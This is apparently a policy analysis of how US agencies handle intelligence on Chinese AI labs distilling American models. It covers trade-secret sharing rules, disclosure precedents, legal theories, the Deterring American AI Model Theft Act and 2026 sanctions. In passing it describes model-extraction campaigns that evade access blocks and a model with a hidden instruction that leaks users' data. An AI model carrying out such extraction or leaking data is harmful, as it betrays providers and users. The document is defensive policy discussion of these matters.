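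### The rule against spying for American companies

Agencies may also hold information that they would like to share with a laboratory but should not. Executive Order 14086 allows them to collect foreign trade secrets through signals intelligence only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, and not "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies" and business sectors.

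Obama had set nearly the same rule in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance. A footnote in that directive specified that identifying breaches of trade rules or sanctions, or "government influence or direction", did not count as competitive advantage. The 2022 order omits the footnote, but its permitted objectives cover much of the same activity, including sanctions evasion and espionage for a foreign government.

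The rule lets Washington distinguish its own spying from China's. In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets that would help its companies compete. Foreign critics consider the distinction self-serving. According to documents leaked by Snowden and reported in 2014, the NSA broke into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei and copied source code. That is consistent with the rule if the NSA's purpose was to understand Huawei's links to the Chinese military or to spy through its equipment.

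The 2022 order still appears to be in force. In September 2025, staff of PCLOB, the federal privacy watchdog, concluded in *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* that every intelligence agency's policies complied with the order. PCLOB had one board member by then, because Trump had removed three in January. A European arrangement for sending personal data to the United States depends on the order. According to the Insights Association's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is Still Working Despite SCOTUS Ruling*, the arrangement was still working after a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that critics thought undermined it.

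Lawfare describes the foundation of that arrangement as "a revocable executive order". Revoking it would disrupt business with Europe, whose highest court is already due to hear a challenge, as Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains. This is a good practical reason to leave the order in place. Outsiders can't be entirely sure of its present terms, because the President may add to the list of permitted objectives and keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

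### When an agency learns how a Chinese model was made

Suppose the NSA intercepts a Chinese laboratory's full internal account of how it trained its newest model. The collection is lawful because the NSA was trying to learn whether the model threatened American security. The account contains some evidence of theft and some original research.

| What the NSA has learned | May it tell an American laboratory? | Reason |
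|---|---|---|
| The accounts and resellers used to query the laboratory's model | Yes | The laboratory can close the accounts |
| How the Chinese engineers test for altered answers | Probably, in outline | The laboratory needs to know that its defence has failed, but does not need the test's code |
| That the Chinese company is using a training method stolen from the laboratory | Yes, but it should not describe the method to the laboratory's rivals | The owner learns only of its own loss |
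| The Chinese engineers' improvements to the stolen method | Not to help it compete | The improvements are foreign trade secrets |
| An original technique that cuts training costs by a third | Not to help it compete | The President and the military may be told, because it changes how fast China can advance |
| A hidden instruction that makes the model leak its users' data | Yes | Anyone running the model needs protection from it |

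A sensible test for sharing information with a laboratory is whether it would use the information to protect something it already has or to build something better. These uses overlap most when the information is about a stolen method. An FBI agent who describes the method in enough detail for its owner to recognise may also reveal improvements the foreign state has made to it. The agent could instead ask the owner to describe what it has lost, and then confirm a match.

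The order restricts the purpose for which agencies *collect* trade secrets, but does not expressly forbid them to share a secret they collected for a proper reason. A lawyer at the NSA could therefore argue that the agency may share the original technique. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, described the policy more broadly in 2013, saying that the agencies neither stole trade secrets for American companies nor gave those companies intelligence to make them more competitive. His version would stop the NSA from sharing the technique. It would also cover secrets from human sources, whereas the written rule applies only to signals intelligence.

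The rule would forbid almost nothing if it let agencies share the technique with OpenAI on the grounds that cheaper training helps to preserve America's lead in AI. That lead may be a matter of national security, but the same could be true of chips, aircraft, batteries and most other advanced industries. Offering the technique to every American laboratory doesn't solve the problem either, because the order mentions whole business sectors as well as companies.

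An older case suggests that officials used to draw the line at giving intelligence to American companies. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies that paid bribes to win contracts. When it caught one, he wrote, it complained to the government whose officials were taking the bribes and told the American competitor nothing. The competitor might still have won the contract as a result. Closing a Chinese laboratory's fraudulent accounts likewise helps an American laboratory commercially, and that seems acceptable when the help is a side effect of stopping misconduct.

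Defence contracts are harder to police. The military might hire an American laboratory to build it a model using the cheaper technique. The contract can forbid the engineers to use the technique in commercial products, but they will still know how it works. The order relies on inspectors general and compliance officers to notice such abuses. The Chinese laboratory could not use the order's complaints procedure, which is open only to individuals from countries that the Attorney General has approved, mostly in Europe.

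### What the law leaves to choice

Diplomatic concerns often affect when the government publicly blames a foreign state for a theft. In 2015 the Obama administration concluded that China had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the White House chose not to accuse it formally, although no statute required officials to keep quiet. According to the Washington Post, they did not want to reveal their evidence, and they regarded the theft as the kind of spying that governments do to each other.

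The omission of a confidence level from the September advisory also looks deliberate. In January 2017 the agencies published an assessment that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. They withheld the intelligence behind this judgement but disclosed that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it and the NSA had moderate confidence. A similar sentence about the Chinese government's awareness of distillation seems unlikely to have exposed anyone.

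### The Sony hack

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its emails. They wanted the studio to cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said the malware resembled code that North Korean hackers had used before, and contained internet addresses that had communicated with addresses linked to known North Korean systems. It added that it had to withhold other evidence to protect sources and methods.

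Many security specialists doubted the FBI's claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures, because hackers copy one another's code and use one another's servers. Marc Rogers, a security researcher, called the published evidence weak. The company Norse suggested that a former Sony employee was involved. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, replied that the hackers had "got sloppy" and had several times connected without disguising their IP addresses. This was better evidence, but disclosing it also showed the hackers which mistake to avoid.

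Later that month the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that this access had helped convince Obama. If so, the most persuasive evidence became public through a leak, and it was the kind of secret the FBI had been trying to keep. It is not known whether the leak damaged the NSA's access.

The public got a much fuller account in September 2018, when prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. A supporting affidavit of more than 170 pages linked email and social media accounts used in the Sony attack to other attacks. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts. They could show a great deal without intercepted communications, but the work took nearly four years, and Park has never stood trial. This precedent is fairly encouraging for distillation cases, because the accounts, payments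 and addresses are mostly in American companies' records, and prosecutors could obtain and publish many of them.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States released intelligence quickly and repeatedly. In early December 2021, officials gave reporters an unclassified document with satellite photographs and warned that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January, they accused Russia of sending saboteurs to stage an attack on its own proxies. In February, they described a Russian plan to fake a video of Ukrainian atrocities using actors and corpses.

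Unlike the satellite pictures, the video plot was hard to check. When State Department spokesman Ned Price announced it, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. Price answered, in effect, that his own statement was the declassified information. Volodymyr Zelensky complained that the warnings were spreading panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. French intelligence thought an invasion was unlikely because Russia would lose too much by it. Many doubters also remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons.

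The disclosures did not deter Russia from invading on 24 February 2022, but they made a staged pretext less believable and probably helped allies agree on sanctions within days. Nobody has shown publicly that the United States lost a source, though it would be unlikely to announce such a loss. Many American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

The invasion settled the main question within three months, but no comparable event would show whether a Chinese ministry knew that StepFun was distilling Claude. Officials who release a thinly supported claim about distillation can't expect later events to confirm it, so they have more reason to publish evidence with it.

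### For and against fuller disclosure

The first argument for disclosure is that an agency can mislead the public by choosing which reports to publish. Suppose an agency has ten reports on whether Chinese officials knew about distillation, and six suggest they did while four suggest they didn't. If it published only three of the six, readers would overestimate the strength of the evidence, even though every word they read was genuine.

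Something similar happened in October 2002, when the CIA drew on a secret estimate to publish an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out many of the estimate's caveats and some agencies' dissent. The public most needed those qualifications, and publishing them would have harmed sources much less than publishing the intelligence itself.

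Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The impossible dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek were easy to find because the agencies had listed the models by name, but an error in the secret reporting behind the word "likely" could go uncorrected for years.

The argument for secrecy is that the companies being watched would also read anything the agencies disclosed. The six companies already test for countermeasures and switch routes when a provider blocks one. If the agencies revealed that they could see a reseller's records, the companies would change resellers. If the agencies quoted an internal message, the company it came from would look for whoever had passed it on. An informant in China could face execution. Agencies that lost access would also lose later warnings, including about the theft of weights, which could matter far more than another report on distillation.

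Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different facts. A distiller can replace an address in minutes, so publishing one does little good once the providers have searched for it. Publishing a quotation from inside the company might settle the dispute, but it could also end the source's career or life. Revealing the confidence level, the dissent and the number of independent sources is much less risky, and the agencies should usually publish at least the first two. Revealing that there were few sources can still be dangerous if only a few people knew the secret.

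### Partial disclosure

Agencies can release technical evidence without explaining how they got it. The NSA, CISA and FBI marked their September advisory TLP:CLEAR, a label that lets recipients share a document freely. They could have used a stricter label to send account details only to the laboratories and their cloud providers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also matched the distillers' methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and described others that the catalogue lacks. A provider can check such findings against its own records, but the findings don't show what a ministry in Beijing knew.

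Congress can examine that question in closed session. The National Security Act requires the President to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Under 50 U.S.C. 3024, agencies write their reports to other committees in a way that protects sources. The House committee that accused DeepSeek in 2025 is one of those other committees, so a report meant only for the intelligence committees could contain more about the Chinese side.

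Closed briefings do little to inform the public, because members of Congress can't repeat what they hear. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked Director of National Intelligence James Clapper in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out only from Snowden's leaks in June.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could read the intelligence and publish their conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, did something similar after Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Its report criticised Microsoft's security in detail and noted that the company had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

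A new panel could examine the September advisory and report whether the evidence supports the word "likely", how confident the agencies were, and whether any of them disagreed. It could do this in two pages without naming a source. The government would still choose the reviewers and control what they saw, so the panel would need to say publicly if it was refused access to anything. Its members should have no stake in an American laboratory, which would rule out many of the people who know most about distillation.

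## From intelligence finding to penalty, April to December 2026

By 4 December 2026 the United States had protested to Beijing about distillation, named six companies and threatened sanctions, but it had announced no penalty for distillation. On other grounds, it sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up, ordered DeepSeek's products off federal civilian systems, and put a subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. By June a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China, so lack of proof was probably not the main obstacle to a penalty.

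### What each response requires

How much evidence officials need depends on whom they have to convince.

| Response | Who decides, and on what evidence | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | The State Department, on whatever it finds convincing | Often only a leaked cable or a short confirmation |
| Entity List | A committee of officials, with reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy | The company's name and a sentence or two of reasons |
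| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | The President, who must find that a foreign party knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft, or gave it significant support | Names, measures and a short statement |
| Emergency economic sanctions | The President, who must declare a national emergency over a foreign threat | An order with general grounds, then names |
| Prosecution | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt | The indictment, and the evidence if a defendant comes to trial |
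| Civil suit | A judge or jury, on the balance of probabilities | The complaint, and any evidence the court does not seal |

Adding a company to the Entity List requires less proof than the other economic penalties. The committee that decides includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Intelligence agencies don't vote, though they can supply the facts. Just Security notes that the record behind a listing often includes classified intelligence and stays undisclosed. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a listed company may never see the case against it.

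The legal basis for financial sanctions over trade-secret theft is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). The theft must be reasonably likely to result in a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or have materially contributed to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023). The act also covers foreign parties that significantly supported such a theft. Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property Based Sanctions Imminent* (2024) says it is unclear how much proof of theft the government would need, or whether a court would have to find a theft first. The act has no procedure of its own for a sanctioned company to argue that the information was never secret, according to Law360's *Parties Will Face Barriers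 Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* (2023).

The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian company that traded in hacking tools under the name Operation Zero (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). A former manager at an American contractor had already pleaded guilty to selling his employer's secrets to Operation Zero. The government next used the act against Ding's start-up, also after a conviction. In a distillation case, the State Department would have no such conviction to rely on and would have to decide for itself that a model's answers are trade secrets.

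A laboratory can sue without waiting for the government, and it needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. But it would have to let the defendant's lawyers examine how it detects distillation. Suing the Chinese state is harder. Feith, in *The First "State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft"*, explains that American law doesn't hold a foreign government vicariously liable for such thefts, and that sovereign immunity would usually block the suit as well. Alibaba, as a private company, has no such immunity, and its shares trade in New York, so it would be a more practical target than DeepSeek.

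### Whether distillation is illegal

The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* calls the legal status of distillation unsettled. American court rulings in related disputes about copying data from websites favour the laboratories on some points and the distillers on others.

The simplest claim is breach of contract. The laboratories' terms forbid customers to use answers to build competing models, and Anthropic's also bar use from China. But a breach isn't a crime, and the laboratory has to prove what it lost. Its contract may be with a reseller rather than the company that trained on the answers. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected a contract claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts. He held that federal copyright law did not allow X to use its terms to create a private version of copyright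 over material it didn't own. A distiller could make the same argument, since the laboratories generally don't own copyright in their models' answers.

Trade-secret law protects information that has value because it is secret. An answer that any customer can buy is unlikely to qualify, and the law expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it). The laboratories have a stronger claim to protection for reasoning steps they deliberately hide. They can also argue that using false identities is "misrepresentation", which the law lists as an improper way to obtain a secret.

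They could cite *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. The defendants used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could still be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them. Distillation resembles this fairly closely, except that a student model does not contain a copy of the teacher's weights or data.

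The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in 2021, in the case of a policeman who had searched a database in return for a bribe. Because he was entitled to use the database, his bad purpose did not make the search a crime under the act. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has probably committed no offence under it. The customer's legal position is weaker once the provider has shut them out. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after a formal demand to stop and changed its internet addresses to get past a block. The companies in the September advisory replaced blocked accounts and switched routes, so the 2016 ruling may give the laboratories their best computer-misuse argument.

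Prosecutors might prefer wire fraud, which covers lies told electronically to obtain money or property. Paying the full price might not protect a distiller. In May 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of contractors who had lied to win a painting job and then did the work, ruling that the victim need not lose money. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as the laboratory's property.

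Copyright offers laboratories the least help. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a person who only writes prompts is generally not the author of what the model produces, and American law doesn't recognise a machine as an author. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer any rights the company has in an answer. A laboratory may have a copyright claim to its source code, but a distiller doesn't copy that code.

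The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against industrial-scale extraction. That seems right if the aim is to stop the extraction, though the laboratories might still win a narrow case about false accounts or repeated evasion of blocks.

### The laboratories' own training data

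Many people object to hearing these complaints from companies that trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep its pirated copies, which numbered more than seven million, in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In the same week as that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, who later presided over Ding's trial, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

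The laboratories reply that American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work for a new purpose, and that learning from a novel doesn't produce a competing novel. By contrast, a distiller uses a chatbot's answers to build another chatbot. A February 2025 ruling supports that distinction. A Delaware judge rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from its rival Westlaw.

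The second part of the reply is that distillers lie to get access. This is true, but it is a weak argument for the laboratories to make. Many of the websites they copied had terms that prohibited copying, and they also used pirated downloads of books. If a court treated training in breach of a website's terms as theft, publishers would have a new legal claim against the laboratories. Sanctions and export controls set no precedent about training, which may be one reason the companies have taken their evidence to Washington instead of to court.

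### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It would avoid most of these legal questions by defining a new kind of misconduct, the "model extraction attack", as extracting the abilities of an American closed model without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or merely violate terms that specifically forbid training on the answers.

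Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of queries, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same signs in February. The bill also covers resellers that knowingly sell companies in China or Russia access that the terms deny them. It exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression.

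As introduced, the bill sets these steps, counted from the day it becomes law:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and the agencies on an export-policy committee finish an assessment. It names the attackers and resellers, counts attempted attacks over two years and estimates the damage. It also identifies any foreign government bodies that gave the attackers material help.
2. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department sends Congress an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed, and publishes advice on detecting distillation. It updates the report annually for three years.
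3. By the same date, the Entity List committee votes on whether to add companies that the assessments have identified.
4. The State Department publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who conducted or directed attacks in the past year.

The finding on government help would go beyond the September advisory, which alleged only that Chinese officials were likely aware. It would also depend heavily on intelligence, but the CIA has only a non-voting seat on the export-policy committee. The voting members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.

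As introduced, the bill has the committee vote only on companies identified in the later, routine assessments, which deal with attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. Just Security describes the vote as covering companies identified through the whole assessment process. Because the vote is due 30 days after the first assessment, there might be hardly any companies to vote on. If that was intentional, it would give distillers a chance to stop. The committee could still list DeepSeek under its existing powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee may have changed the wording on the vote when it amended the bill.

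The bill would give laboratories a channel to report distillation to the Commerce Department voluntarily, quickly and confidentially. As introduced, it does not explicitly protect them from lawsuits or antitrust claims. It bars officials from publishing a laboratory's confidential information without its permission, which protects the laboratory but could leave readers of the public list with little evidence to examine.

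The President may, but need not, freeze an attacker's American assets and ban transactions with it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. According to the article in Just Security, this discretion gives Washington leverage because a company that stops can avoid the sanctions. But it also lets a president ignore an inconvenient finding, as the administration did with DeepSeek's listing in June.

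### Objections to the bill, and its place in Congress

FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Critics mostly accept the aim but object to the definitions. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026) describes their complaint that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change often. A laboratory could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and want the bill to protect open-source development and safety research.

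They also object that the public list could rest largely on the laboratories' own disclosures, with no independent check, and they want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This is the better of the two complaints, because a summary could be short enough to protect a source and would have exposed the impossible dates in the September advisory's account of DeepSeek.

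Cloud companies worry about compliance because they would have to screen customers for links to listed Chinese laboratories and their affiliates. Full sanctions could also affect American businesses that have built products on downloadable Chinese models, so the Just Security article recommends licences and transition periods.

The committee approved the amended bill, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. By early December congressional leaders had approved three other China measures for the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. These were the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which deal with chips and chip-making equipment. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 8283 before its term ends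 in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control. The unanimous committee vote suggests it would have a fair chance there.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder alternative that appeared on 22 October, would impose no penalties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

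### Protests and delays, April to September

On 24 April, the day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly instructed its diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The instructions mentioned a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, that the department had sent to Beijing. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that any of this would work because China's laboratories had too much to gain. He thought chip controls were a better tool and suspected that the White House had left them out of its plans because Trump would soon meet Xi Jinping.

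That meeting was due in Beijing on 14 May. China wanted Washington to take more than 1,000 Chinese firms off its trade blacklists, according to The Next Web. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) says DeepSeek's alleged offence was helping China's military and intelligence services, so distillation might not have been a reason for the proposed listing.

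Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened penalties for distillation specifically. He wrote on X that if it crossed the line into theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". His wording does not specify where that line is. CNN quoted the post in its report on the September advisory, but he seems to have written it in July, since SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) appeared on 21 July. The threat therefore probably came before the agencies published their findings.

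China's embassy answered the advisory by calling the American complaints about distillation a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the next day that China's progress came from self-reliance, and proposed that the two countries cooperate more. In CNN's account, neither reply addressed the evidence about a particular company.

Xi visited Washington later in September. Axios reported that on the 25th the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Chinese officials called the latter forum simply an AI dialogue. The two governments could discuss distillation in either forum, but neither has announced a commitment to stop it.

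### Penalties on other grounds, October and November

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Director can release intelligence, so Clayton is well placed to decide how much evidence accompanies any future penalty for model theft. As a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, he also knows what evidence a court would require.

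The sanctions over Ding's theft followed on 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department based them on an investigation by the Justice Department and FBI. The State Department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from theft on or after 5 January 2023, the date the sanctions law took effect. Ding had begun uploading Google's files in May 2022, so only the last four months of those uploads and his December 2023 download could count toward that finding.

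*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists consequences including a freeze on the companies' American assets and a ban on nearly all transactions except imports of goods. MiraclePlus said that nobody had contacted it beforehand and that it hoped to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication", The Straits Times reported.

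China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified "necessary measures" in response, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China could retaliate by using a 2021 law to freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in foreign sanctions, or by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025. No specific retaliation for the October sanctions has become public.

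On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools built on its downloadable models. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the department feared users' data could reach servers in China, where the government could demand it. The intelligence community had been under a similar order since December 2025. Neither order depends on how DeepSeek trained its models.

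On 23 November, the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, together with the cloud company Megaspeed and five other firms. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any of them had. Alibaba told The Business Times (*US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*) that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would take all available legal steps. Apex's listing is the easiest to mistake for a punishment for distillation, because Anthropic had attributed by far the largest distillation campaign to operators linked to Alibaba.

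Such challenges can succeed against other kinds of blacklist. In October a federal judge sided with Alibaba over its place on a Pentagon list of companies said to support China's military, and blocked some of the restrictions, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cited Reuters. Companies have much less opportunity to sue over the Entity List.

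Megaspeed's case shows how long a penalty can take even when suspicion is strong. American investigators began looking at the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The listing came less than four weeks later. Publicity and pressure from Congress seem to have prompted it, after two years of investigation had not. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, and Trump took Commerce's side.

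### Whether penalties change behaviour

The best-studied precedent began on 19 May 2014, when the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of a Chinese military hacking unit. Prosecutors accused them of hacking a trade union and five American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on hacking. None of the officers has stood trial.

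In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreign hackers and those who profited from stolen trade secrets. By late summer his officials were signaling that sanctions on Chinese companies were close. China sent a senior security official to negotiate, and during Xi's visit in September the two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking for commercial gain.

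The security company FireEye's 2016 report *Red Line Drawn* studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found that successful break-ins had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed the fall to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The timing fits both the indictment and the military reforms well. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, and some groups had probably become more careful.

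The improvement was partial and did not last. CrowdStrike reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and the next month prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies around the world. The pressure of 2014 and 2015 probably reduced the hacking for a time, and may also have pushed China toward quieter methods.

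Distillation would be harder to reduce this way. Xi could order military officers to stop hacking American companies, but distillation is carried out by private companies that buy access through resellers, and a new account costs very little. The 2015 promise wouldn't clearly cover it either. Chinese officials could be aware of distillation but not "knowingly support" it, and buying answers from a chatbot may not count as hacking.

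The evidence so far suggests that public accusations and diplomatic protests do little by themselves to discourage companies. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February 2026, and the State Department complained to Beijing about both in April. Yet Anthropic's count for DeepSeek rose from about 150,000 exchanges in its first report to 12.1 million in fourteen days of July, and its count for Moonshot rose more than sixfold. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and some of the later traffic consisted of customers' questions that the two companies had passed on to Claude.

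Obama's threat in 2015 was credible partly because China wanted to avoid sanctions just before a summit. In June 2026, by contrast, Washington wanted to avoid trouble and held the listings back. Even if the listing goes ahead, it may not hurt DeepSeek much, because export rules already restrict its access to the best American chips. Sanctions could have more effect on investors, resellers and cloud companies that do business abroad. Within a day, MiraclePlus began trying to get off the list.
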